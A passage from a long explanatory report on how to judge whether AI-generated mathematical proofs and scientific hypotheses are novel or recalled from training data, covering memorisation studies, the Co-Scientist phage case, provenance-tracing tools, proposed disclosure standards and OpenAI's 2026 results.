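The comparison with a reference model accounts for functions that have an obvious solution. If a model without the extra training writes the same function, the match is not evidence of memorization. Disputes over proofs have the same problem, because a matching argument may be the natural one.

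Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the data. The models also reproduced 0.3% to 1.0% nearly verbatim when the reference model did not. A text comparison missed more than 90% of the functions that the execution test flagged. In one example, a 32-billion-parameter model rewrote a function so heavily that the BLEU score was only 0.26, but its version matched the original on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none. The 32-billion-parameter model memorised 20% to 70% more functions in this way than the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family. Functional memorisation was also associated with many variants of similar code in the training data, so repetition seems to matter for logic as well as for wording.

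This is the best available evidence that a model can keep the substance of a training example while changing its form, but it has limits. Seeing the code before a function gives the model a strong hint about what comes next. The reference models also lack far more training data than the function in question, so some of the difference could come from a general improvement in programming. And the percentages come from a selection of distinctive functions in open models, so they can't be applied directly to proofs by a frontier model.

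There is less evidence about recall across languages. TildeOpen's Estonian medical text suggests that training on a document in several languages might help a model recall it in one of them. But the same text also appeared several times in Estonian, and one document is not enough to separate the effect of translation from that of repetition.

When a model rephrases material from its training data, it leaves no copied sentence or log entry. A specialist who knows the source may recognise it, as Miller did with the sphere-packing argument, and a developer could look for it in the training data. Asking the model is unreliable because, as Mossel points out, current models keep no record linking their output to the documents behind it, and they often make up references when users ask for them. He adds that users can make things worse by announcing that a result is new after reading in the model's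 output that a search for it found nothing.

### The co-scientist and the phage tails

A model can also produce something new by combining published results, as Astra did when it connected Kun's theorem with the Kun–Thom theorem. The best-known example outside mathematics involves Google's Co-Scientist, first presented as the "AI co-scientist". Its agents, built on Gemini, propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In 2024 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave it a question that his team had already answered in work not yet published.

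The question concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a capsid, a shell that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to particular bacteria and injects the DNA. Some stretches of bacterial DNA spread by travelling in phage particles. Almost identical members of one family of them, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), turned up in different species. It was unclear how they had spread between species, because a phage tail normally fits only a narrow range of bacteria.

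Within two days, Co-Scientist returned five ranked hypotheses. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top one matched the team's finding that cf-PICIs use the tails of various phages to reach a wider range of hosts. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

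The previously unpublished part appeared in *Cell* as *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski et al., 2025). It showed that cf-PICIs release tailless capsids, which can attach outside the cell to tails from phages that infect other species. The tail then determines which bacteria the capsid can enter. To test the idea, the team mixed tailless capsids from *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with loose phage tails from *E. coli*. *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (Horizons, 2025) reports that a pending patent had kept the results unpublished, and concludes that Co-Scientist could not have known about them.

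That is fair for the experiments, but much of the idea was already public. In January 2023 the same group had published *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands…* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023). The paper established that cf-PICIs make their own capsids, pack their own DNA into them and need only a tail from a phage. It also reported finding the family in both main divisions of bacteria. Biologists already knew that the tail largely determines which bacteria a phage can infect. The remaining step was to suppose that a cf-PICI could pick up tails from phages of other species.

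The researchers had not taken that step in 2023 because they thought the elements could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell. Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, suggests that Co-Scientist may have reached the answer because it missed this apparent restriction. Penadés said, "Everything was already published, but in different bits."

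#### What the prompt gave away

Co-Scientist had help finding those bits. Horizons reports that Tiago Costa, who led the work with Penadés, gave its models the research question, an introduction and a list of references. According to the article that Kowatek reposted, the team also gave the system the 2023 paper. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes the input as "minimal background information". The input may have been short, but it included or cited the paper that contained most of the answer.

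Penadés said in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that his team deliberately chose a problem it had already worked on. This made the answer easy to check, but people who knew the answer had framed the question. Asking how cf-PICIs spread across species assumes that they do. A reference list compiled by people who have solved a problem also leaves out most of the papers that would not have helped. Choosing what to read is a large part of research, and the team had done much of it in advance.

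The team had some evidence that the hint was not enough by itself. Penadés said the team had tried other AI systems on the market and none found the answer. Some failed even when the team gave them the paper that describes it. This weakens the comparison, because if a system cannot extract the answer from a paper it was given, its failure without the paper is weak evidence that the answer was hard to find.

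The hypothesis was new to the literature, but it went only one step beyond a paper in the prompt. The step was still useful, and the group that knew the subject best had not taken it at first. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she was not surprised that an AI could create new knowledge by combining existing information, though she called the Google study "more of a showcase paper". The popular contrast between two days for the AI and most of a decade for the team is misleading, because the team also had to demonstrate the mechanism in the laboratory.

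Google's later accounts make the hypothesis look more independent than it was. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the result as "known only inside his lab" and does not mention the 2023 paper, so a reader would think the whole idea had been private.

Anyone with the full transcript, including any attached files, can easily see hints in a prompt. The user has the transcript and the developer usually does too, but other people depend on one of them to publish it. Combinations of existing ideas are harder to judge, even with the transcript. A specialist may recognise the parts, but showing that nobody had connected them before requires searching for the connection itself.

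#### What the system looked up

Co-Scientist could also search the web, so it may have read the 2023 paper or related work during the test, whatever the team supplied. A log of its searches and opened pages would show whether it did, but not whether it took a particular idea from those pages or would have had it anyway. The improvements Gottweis and colleagues still want to make include tracing a claim to the specific figure or data behind it.

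Retrieval can also help a system recognise earlier work. When Co-Scientist proposed the drug KIRA6 against a form of leukaemia, its novelty review noted that others had already studied the drug's target in that disease, though not with KIRA6, and rated the idea moderately novel. But the system relies on open-access literature, so both its search and its novelty review could miss an earlier study behind a paywall.

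### Tools for tracing an output to its source

Where no log exists, the remaining option is to compare the output with the training data. The largest public system for doing so is OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its OLMo models. The institute publishes everything it trains these models on, including the post-training data. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct that comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a procedure with five steps:

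1. Find the longest runs of tokens in the model's response that also occur, word for word, in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive runs. The program multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the smallest products, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents that contain each run.
4. Merge runs that overlap, and merge extracts from the same document.
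5. Rank the documents by how many informative words they share with the prompt and response.

Searching trillions of tokens in this way would take far too long without an index. OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program can then look up a phrase roughly as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The search takes four and a half seconds for an average response of about 450 tokens.

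Liu and colleagues tried OLMoTrace on OLMo's solution to a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. OLMo had to calculate the number of ways to choose four things from ten, and OLMoTrace found that calculation in the post-training data. The match is uninformative because many textbooks contain the same calculation, and finding it in the data doesn't show how the model came to solve the problem. The researchers warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an output or as a citation for it.

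OLMoTrace can also easily miss a source when no one is trying to hide it. Renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks the matching runs of text wherever a new name appears. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens but scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on fragments longer than 15 tokens. The score is a 100-point measure of how highly each tool ranks the true source. Longer fragments contain more renamed variables, and the pieces between them are too short and common to identify a source.

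#### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to work out whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text. If a text x has T tokens, its loss is

L(x) = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)],

where p(x₂), for example, is the probability that the model gives to the second token after seeing the first. A low loss means that the model predicts the text well, which may be because it trained on it. But a model also predicts clichés and routine algebra well without having seen the particular text. A better test therefore subtracts this loss from the loss of a comparable model that did not train on the text. A large difference suggests that the first model did.

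In practice a comparable model is hard to find, and even a sound result can be ambiguous. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* lists predictable wording and near duplicates among the reasons recall is hard to attribute. If a lemma appears in a preprint, a thesis and some lecture notes, a low loss on the preprint could come from training on any of them. The test also needs the model's token probabilities, which Ahmed and colleagues could not get from the commercial systems they studied. An outsider also has to suspect a particular source before running the test, and a positive result shows only that the model probably trained on that text or something close to it, not whether it drew on the text for a given proof.

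#### Training-data attribution

That second question is the subject of training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. The ideal experiment would remove one example, train the model again from scratch and see whether the output changed. Nobody can afford to do this for each document behind a frontier model. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining:

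influence of z on q ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is a training example and q is the output. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z changes as the parameters change, which determines the direction in which training on z pushes them. ∇L(q) measures the same thing for the output. The matrix H measures how sharply the total training loss curves around the model's current parameters, and its inverse corrects for some parameters being much easier to move than others. A large positive number means that training on z made q more likely.

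Influence functions do not depend directly on shared words, so in principle they could connect an output to a source that expresses the same idea differently. But Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for training data with trillions of tokens. They also require access to the model's parameters and training data, so for a proprietary model only the developer could use them.

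Researchers have tested attribution methods on meaning rather than wording, but only on a small scale. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a faster attribution method, describes an experiment in which researchers train an existing language model further on a set of abstracts and pick out facts that it gets right only afterwards. The method then has to find the abstracts that express each fact. This test is closer to what a dispute over a proof needs, but an abstract can state a fact in one sentence, while the idea behind a proof may take many pages and draw on several papers.

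### A lemma in new notation

An example from graph theory shows where these tools fail. A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. In 1907 Willem Mantel published a theorem that can be put like this:

*A graph with n points and more than n²/4 edges contains three points that are all joined to one another.*

Now suppose that a model trained on this version produces the following lemma:

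*Let A be a symmetric n × n matrix of 0s and 1s, with 0s on its diagonal. If the entries of A add up to more than n²/2, then the trace of A³ is positive.*

The two statements are equivalent. To translate the first into the second, we number the points and put a 1 in row i and column j of the matrix whenever points i and j are joined. Each edge produces two 1s, so n²/4 edges correspond to n²/2 entries equal to 1. The trace of A³, the sum of its diagonal entries, counts the three-step walks that return to their starting point. Every such walk follows a triangle, so the trace is positive exactly when the graph contains one. Yet the statements share almost no text apart from the letter n and a few common words.

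| Tool | What it would do with the matrix version | Who could use it on a proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| Text-overlap search, as in OLMoTrace | Miss the graph version, and probably return unrelated documents with stock phrases about symmetric matrices | The developer |
| BLEU comparison with a suspected source | Give a score close to zero | Anyone who has the source |
| Membership inference on a suspected source | Suggest that the graph version was in the training data, without showing that the model used it | Anyone with the source and the model's token probabilities |
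| Influence functions | Possibly rank the graph version highly, at a prohibitive cost for the whole corpus | The developer |
| A language model asked to compare the two | Probably recognise the match | Anyone who has the source |

Text-overlap search is the only one of these tools fast enough to cover a whole frontier-scale corpus, but it matches wording, not meaning. A language model can compare meanings, but somebody has to give it the right pair of texts. Meeus and colleagues used language models as judges and found them the best substitute for running the code. They did better than measures of code structure and better than embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. A judge identified 68% of the functional matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs. False alarms should be much rarer among unrelated documents, but even a rate of one in a million would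 leave about 3,200 documents to read in a corpus the size of OLMo's.

A proof checker would not help match the lemmas. In ordinary logic, any two theorems imply each other, because both are true whatever else one assumes, so a Lean proof that the graph and matrix versions are equivalent would not show that they express the same idea. The test that Meeus and colleagues devised for code also has no obvious counterpart for proofs. Programs that work differently inside often give different results on some input, but all correct proofs of a theorem reach the same conclusion, even if they share no ideas.

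## What developers would have to disclose for outsiders to judge

Most tools for tracing an idea require access to the training data, so how well outsiders can judge a claim of discovery depends on what the developer releases. Mossel proposes the most demanding standard. He treats the claim that a model reasoned its way to a result as a scientific claim, which by Karl Popper's criterion must be refutable, meaning that some possible evidence would count against it. Finding the same argument in the training data would be such evidence, but nobody outside the company can currently search that data.

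### Mossel's four items

Mossel wants developers to publish four things with any discovery that they attribute to an AI system:

1. the training algorithm, meaning the exact code that trained the model
2. the full training data, indexed and searchable
3. the model itself, meaning its architecture and weights (another word for its parameters)
4. the transcript of the work that led to the discovery

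The transcript would show how much of the idea came from people. Many AI products carry summaries from one conversation into the next, so Mossel asks for the context of every chat behind a result, not only the one that produced the proof.

Outsiders could repeat the work if they had access to the model. Developers update commercial models continuously, and Mossel points out that even the original team may be unable to reproduce its own experiment from a complete transcript. OpenAI replaced the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof with a further trained version partway through, so it would have to preserve at least two sets of weights. Outsiders who had the weights could also give the model the problem alone a hundred times, count how often it found the proof, and get the token probabilities needed for membership inference.

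Mossel says little about what disclosing the training code would add. The code would mainly show which documents the developer filtered out, how many times the model trained on the rest, and whether the grader in reinforcement learning had an answer key. Without the code, a reader who finds a lemma in the dataset cannot tell whether the model trained on it fifty times or never.

Mossel calls the training data "perhaps" the most important of the four. Outsiders can partly make up for a missing transcript by running their own experiments, but they have no substitute for the data. Google DeepMind's team had complete logs for Aletheia and still could not say whether its answer to Erdős-1089 came from the Bannais' 1981 paper. Mossel would count the same lemma as evidence of reasoning or of plagiarism, depending on whether somebody can point to a near-duplicate in the training data. No major commercial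 developer publishes that data. Mossel names IBM's Granite models as an exception, and the Allen Institute's OLMo models are another.

None of the four items on the list clearly covers failed attempts, though Mossel argues elsewhere in the paper that nobody can evaluate claims of efficiency without seeing those attempts. A transcript of the chat that led to a proof, for example, leaves out all the chats that failed.

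Mossel would accept an AI discovery as scientifically valid only if all four items were public, which would exclude the Navier–Stokes proof and OpenAI's other results of 2026. This standard is too strict if "discovery" means the theorem, since a Lean-checked theorem is true whatever the developer keeps secret. It is more reasonable for the claim that the model found the idea by itself, though full release would not guarantee an answer, because a reworded idea can be hard to find even with complete access. No frontier developer seems likely to publish everything, so it matters what outsiders could judge from weaker disclosures.

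### Weaker disclosures, roughly in order of strength

| Disclosure | Question it can answer | Cost to the developer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated cutoff | Did a source appear too late for training? | Almost none | Everything that existed before the date |
| List of sources | Did the developer collect from this journal, archive or site? | Low, though it may reveal licensing deals | Whether a given idea was in the material |
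| Count of relevant documents | How much did the data contain on this topic? | A few searches | What the documents say, and whether the search terms were fair |
| Search service | Does this passage, or something like it, occur in the data? | Engineering work, and a risk of leaking private or copyrighted text | Ideas in a form that the search cannot match |
| Supervised inspection | What does the data contain on one disputed point? | Secure facilities, staff time and usually lawyers | Whatever the inspectors may not repeat in public |
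| Independent auditor | Did a specialist with full access find the idea? | Fees, and trusting an outsider with trade secrets | Whether the auditor was competent and independent |
| Cryptographic commitment | Is this the same dataset that the developer had on an earlier date? | Very low | The contents, and whether training used all of them and nothing else |
| Full release | Was the idea in the data, as far as anyone can find it? | The loss of a commercial advantage, and legal exposure | Whether the model drew on it |

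A dated cutoff can rule out copying from a particular source, but it cannot prove copying. For example, a cutoff ruled out the possibility that Aletheia had trained on Wouter van Doorn's comment about Erdős-935. To be useful, the date has to be the latest for any of the training data, and the developer should also give the date of any cached copy of the internet. Even then, an idea may be older than its first publication. If a mathematician discusses a lemma with a chatbot in June and posts it in a preprint in September, a July cutoff does not rule out that the lemma was in the training data.

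Broad lists of sources already exist, partly because European law requires a summary. The entry "math sites" in Anthropic's summary is too vague to help in a dispute over one theorem. A list of individual papers would let a specialist check whether the training data included Kun's 2016 theorem. But a published theorem would nearly always be on the list, and its presence would not show whether the model used it. A detailed list would be more informative about private material, such as a publisher's archive or a collection of problems from paid experts, because outsiders cannot guess whether the developer had it.

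Developers could provide a little more detail, with little effort, by counting relevant documents in their training data. For the non-sofic group, OpenAI could search for documents that cite both Kun's theorem and the Kun–Thom theorem, and publish the number. If there were none apart from Kun and Thom's own papers, it would be less likely that somebody had already written down how to connect the theorems. If there were two hundred, most would probably be surveys and bibliographies that mention both in passing. A weakness of this method is that the developer chooses the search terms, so outsiders should be able to suggest them.

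#### A search service

A search service would let outsiders run their own queries without downloading the corpus. OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens in seconds, so the size of a frontier corpus is probably not the main obstacle. But a search for exact wording would miss Mantel's theorem written in matrix notation. Matching by meaning would need a great deal of computing and would still miss some sources.

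Even if the service reports only whether a phrase occurs, it can leak the data. Someone can enter the beginning of a private document, try every possible next word, keep the one that produces a match, and continue until they have the whole text. A developer could make this harder by limiting the number of queries, admitting only registered researchers, or excluding user data. But excluding user data would make the service useless to a mathematician who wants to know whether the model was trained on their own chats. The developer could instead let people search only the conversations from their own accounts and show which ones were used in training.

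#### Inspection under a court's supervision

US copyright suits have already forced OpenAI to let outsiders examine its training data. In 2024 it agreed on inspection terms with a group of authors who were suing it, including the comedian Sarah Silverman. Their representatives could inspect the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection, after signing a confidentiality agreement. They could not bring phones, cameras or their own computers into the room.

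In a separate suit, The New York Times searched OpenAI's data on two virtual machines that the company had set up. The newspaper's lawyers told the court in November 2024 that their side had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the search data from one machine. The engineers recovered most of it, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the newspaper's team had to redo much of the work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI disputed their account and blamed a settings change that the lawyers had requested.

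These cases show that a developer can let opponents inspect its data without publishing it, but the process is slow and the inspectors depend heavily on the developer's machines and staff. The newspaper had an easier task than a mathematician would have, because it was looking for its own articles and could match the wording. A mathematician might not even get as far as an inspection. US copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so someone whose lemma turns up in different words would have a weak claim.

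#### An auditor

An independent auditor could do the same work without a lawsuit and publish the conclusion. The audit would need an engineer who can search the corpus and a specialist who can recognise the idea in another field's notation. It would also need a rule about who picks them, since an auditor who depends on the developer for future contracts has a reason to be lenient.

The work would grow quickly with the number of results. A language model could compare the key idea with every document and pass likely matches to the specialist. Even with one false alarm per million documents, checking the matches from a corpus the size of OLMo's would take the specialist around 270 hours at five minutes a document, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, for one idea. This is manageable for a Millennium Prize problem, but a few hundred results at once would take one person about fifty years,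 so an auditor would have to check a sample, preferably chosen at random and without telling the developer in advance.

#### Commitments to a dataset

A developer could also promise to show its data later if a dispute arises, but outsiders would not know whether it had removed something in the meantime. A cryptographic commitment solves this problem with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same string.

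The developer hashes every document, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one string is left. It publishes that string, which reveals practically nothing about the documents but commits the developer to that exact collection. To prove later that the collection included a particular document, the developer discloses the document and one neighbouring hash from each level. For 3.2 billion documents, the proof needs 32 neighbouring hashes, which at 32 bytes each total about a kilobyte.

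Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram. He revealed the sentence two years later and could then prove that he had known the law in 1676. A mathematician could likewise publish the hash of a draft before typing the draft into a chatbot. This would prove that the draft existed by that date, but not that anyone had trained a model on it.

A commitment does not prove that the published string covers all the training data, because a developer could leave out a folder of user chats before computing the hashes. An auditor could test for this by choosing a random stretch of the training run, loading the model parameters saved at its start, and repeating the training on the committed documents. If the result differs from the parameters saved at the end by more than the small variation caused by hardware, the commitment omits documents used in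 training or includes extra ones. To allow this test, the developer would have to save the parameters regularly and record the order in which it used the documents. If the model is still training while it works on a problem, the developer would also need to publish a new commitment whenever it added data.

When the developer publishes the string matters more than the mathematics behind it. Publishing it before the model starts on a problem rules out a later clean-up, but a string published after a complaint is of very little use.

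### How much an empty search should change someone's mind

Whoever searches the data will most likely report finding nothing. A better search makes that result more reassuring, and the worked example below uses invented probabilities to show how much more.

Let p be the chance, before anyone searches, that the key idea of a proof was somewhere in the training data. Let r be the search's recall, the share of such ideas that it finds when they are there. Assume that specialists check every match, so that the search never reports an idea that was absent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the idea was in the data after an empty search is

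p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)].

The numerator is the chance that the idea was in the training data and the search missed it. The denominator adds the chance that the idea was never there. If an outsider starts with p at 0.3 and the search has a recall r of 0.8, finding nothing lowers the probability that the idea was there to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70), or about 0.08, which is a large drop. With a recall of only 0.3, the probability falls to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.70), or about 0.23, so the outsider has learned little.

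| Recall of the search | Someone who starts at 0.3 ends at | Someone who starts at 0.7 ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 68% | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.32 |

If a plain text search did as badly on proofs as it did on rewritten code, its recall would be about 10% at best, so an empty result would be very weak evidence that a proof was missing from the corpus. The 68% figure comes from the language-model judge that Meeus and colleagues used. It is optimistic here because the judge was given the right pair of programs to compare, whereas a search over a whole corpus has to find the pair.

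Three empty results from a weak search are still weak evidence that no matching document exists. If each search had a recall of 30% and the misses were independent, three empty results would lower a prior probability of 0.3 that such a document exists to about 0.13. But searches that use similar methods tend to miss the same documents, so the true figure would be higher. For example, all three may miss a Russian thesis in unusual notation.

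Outsiders should multiply a search's recall by the probability that whoever runs it would report a match. If the developer runs the search itself with a recall of 80%, and an outsider thinks there is an even chance that the developer would keep quiet about a match, the outsider should treat the recall as 40%. An announcement that nothing turned up then lowers a prior probability of 0.3 only to about 0.20. Much of an auditor's value comes from being trusted to report a match, even if its software is no better than the developer's.

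A developer that reports finding no match in its training corpus should also report the search's recall. It could measure this by taking a hundred obscure lemmas known to be in the corpus, asking specialists to restate them in other notation, and counting how many of the originals the search finds from the restated versions. Famous theorems would be a poor choice because the corpus contains so many versions of them that almost any search would find one.

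A match would establish that the idea was not new to the model, but, like a match in OLMoTrace, it would not show that the model drew on that source.

### What mathematicians have asked for

The actual requests have been more modest than Mossel's. The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Peter Woit's *A Modest Proposal* (2026) called on mathematicians to adopt a version of the ethical standards of experimental science. Woit, of Columbia University's mathematics department, thinks anyone who proves a theorem with AI agents should explain in detail how they used the agents. For Navier–Stokes, he wanted to know which agents and training data OpenAI had used, what prompts it had given, and when.

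Priority is only one of Woit's reasons for this. If OpenAI describes its methods, other mathematicians can adopt and improve them. The prompts would also help a journal decide what to publish, since a result that came from typing "solve problem X" may deserve different treatment from one that depended on human insight. Mossel argues that others should be able to repeat the experiment, but Woit does not rely on that argument, because mathematicians have traditionally checked the proof instead.

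A reader objected that nobody asks human mathematicians how they came to have an idea, and that a paper need not describe the moment when someone saw the answer after years of thought. Woit replied that his concern was how the mathematical community should deal with powerful new research tools. The objection is fair for a proof whose credit nobody disputes, but weaker when the source of the idea is in question, because colleagues do ask people what they had read and whom they had talked to. Woit admits that questions of priority will be hard to sort out even with his proposal, because they involve the training data.

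The more influential request came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). OpenAI had asked some of its members about joining an external advisory board, but they and the company agreed that they would form an independent group instead. The group has nine members, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer, and Melanie Wood, who had found uncredited ideas in the unit distance proof. The members are unpaid for this work and have no power over any company's decisions.

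Their first task was urgent. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI said that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, and did not give details. AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. Eight days after OpenAI's statement it published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which sets out what a lab should do when it releases proofs that nobody yet understands:

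- search the literature for ideas related to those in the proof, cite the papers that introduced them, and write the proof up in the style of a normal mathematical paper
- deposit the results in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls and that records later changes
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a chain of thought (which may be a summary), the time taken and the estimated cost of computation for each result
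- formalise the proofs as far as possible, and say clearly how far this has got
- explain how the model came to work on each problem and, for a large batch, how the lab chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve

None of these items covers training data, which matters most for judging originality. AGMAI asks for less than Woit on that point, but for more on failures, cost and citations. Woit does not mention failed problems, and he later praised the group's recommendations.

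AGMAI can do without the training data for some purposes because it says a lab should cite the paper that introduced an idea even if the lab's model "discovered those ideas independently". Miller would therefore get credit for the sphere-packing argument whether or not Astra had learned it from his paper, and OpenAI would have to find the paper. AGMAI acknowledges that current models may be unable to match the attribution that mathematicians expect from one another, but does not accept this as an excuse for leaving attribution to others.

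The rule cannot help someone whose idea is unpublished, because a literature search will not find it. Good citation also does not show what a model can do, because even when a proof credits all its ingredients, a reader cannot tell whether the step that joined them was in a thesis, a forum post or a chat that the model had trained on. The only items on AGMAI's list that bear on this are the prompts and a summary of the reasoning, which would not reveal whether the model recalled the step from training.

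### OpenAI's October release against the list

OpenAI released its results on 6 October, a week after AGMAI's recommendations, and said it had drawn on them. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It was the first real test of how much a developer would disclose after a respected group had recommended what to publish.

OpenAI disclosed its failures fairly well, publishing statistics on the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems in the release and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number roughly 234, or about 6% of everything the model attempted. Counting every problem in the release raises that to 9%. Either rate is remarkable for a single system working on open problems, but both are much lower than the 45% that OpenAI had reported for an earlier set. The rate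 may be lower because the problems were harder rather than because the model was weaker, so AGMAI also wants labs to explain how they choose problems.

Prompts were scarcer. Leech and colleagues found them only for the ten proofs that also came with summaries of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's announcement mentions the summaries but not the prompts. Leech and colleagues also object to calling these compressed summaries "reasoning traces". AGMAI explicitly allows summaries but calls for one with every result.

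OpenAI's description of its procedure makes the missing prompts hard to justify. The company says that a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), which quotes Scientific American. If so, the missing prompts would fit in one small text file. They would still be worth reading because a prompt can contain hints. A prompt that states only the conjecture gives nothing away, but adding "find a counterexample" tells the model that the conjecture is false, and recommending a technique may supply the idea on which the proof depends.

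OpenAI estimated that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. They point out that a budget this small rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents like the one that worked on Navier–Stokes. The estimate also helps outsiders a little in judging where a result's ideas came from, since a single agent on a small budget has fewer opportunities to collect ideas from other agents.

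The average does not describe the most famous result in the release, a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more computing. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal". According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers that survive a series of exclusions) and describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible.

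That description is specific enough for specialists to check against the literature. To find out whether the connection was also new to the model, someone would have to search the training data for documents that discuss both methods. OpenAI could count such documents with very little effort, and the count would be unusually informative here because few people write about both.

OpenAI followed the other recommendations in part. It put the papers in its own GitHub repository, although AGMAI wanted one outside any lab's control, and said it was still looking at community-hosted alternatives. It identified the model only as an internal frontier model. It supplied Lean proofs for many of the results. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in mathematics at this level. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated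 math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected outright the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on closed models.

OpenAI's announcement includes nothing about training data, and AGMAI had not requested any in its list for an initial release. A developer could comply with every item on that list and still leave outsiders unable to tell whether a key idea was new to the model. Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to work out whether the proofs contained important new ideas or were, in a phrase that Slashdot quotes, "mostly mash-ups of existing techniques". They can do this using the papers and the literature. Judging whether the ideas were new to the model would be faster and more certain if OpenAI published the model's training cutoff and let an auditor search its training data for the central ideas of even ten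 of the 372 results.

AGMAI's list is also limited to results that nobody understands yet, which became relevant six weeks later, when Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI asks only for the traditional preprint, peer review and talks. Alpöge published his Lean library and has described how he steered Claude towards the decisive idea. If he understands the whole argument, the recommendations would not require him to publish any of his prompts. Woit's proposal would, since it covers anyone who uses AI agents. It is the better rule for judging where an idea came from, because a person can understand a proof completely without knowing whether the model that suggested its main step had learned that step from someone else.

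## Testing for novelty without seeing the training data

Until developers disclose more, outsiders have to test for novelty indirectly. They can give a model problems whose answers nobody has published, ask specialists to look for sources, try to reproduce a result with a model whose training data is public, or compare the proofs that rival companies' models produce. Each test relies on an assumption only the developer can check, usually that the training data ended when the developer says it did and contained no private copy of the answer.

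### Fresh problems with withheld answers

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions that they had answered in their own research but not yet published. Most were lemmas, minor theorems on the way to a larger result. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that each proof was roughly five pages or less and that the group had never put it online or presented it in a talk. They posted the proofs in encrypted form, so that nobody could read them early and the group could not alter them later, and released them on 13 February. Anyone could enter any AI system, including one that searched the web, but the rules did not allow mathematicians to help it.

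Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was confident that no model's training data could contain the problems, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. Within days, part of an answer to Martin Hairer's question turned up online. He had asked whether adding a fixed smooth function to a random field from quantum field theory changes which events have probability zero. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that Hairer had overlooked a partial proof on his own website, and that the Wayback Machine had archived it. In the organisers' tests, GPT-5.2 Pro cited this very short sketch as if it were a detailed proof. The sketch did not lead any of the tested models to a correct solution, but Hairer's oversight shows that even the author of a result can be wrong about whether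 it is public.

In the organisers' own tests, public models correctly answered only two questions, and both were closely related to existing work. Joe Kileel's question was a variant of a theorem he had published with two colleagues in 2024. The model constructed the same algebraic relations as Kileel but gave a different proof that they worked. Tamara Kolda had asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations, and the model's method was faster than hers. She searched online for a few technical terms and found its main idea in an existing preprint, which the model had not cited.

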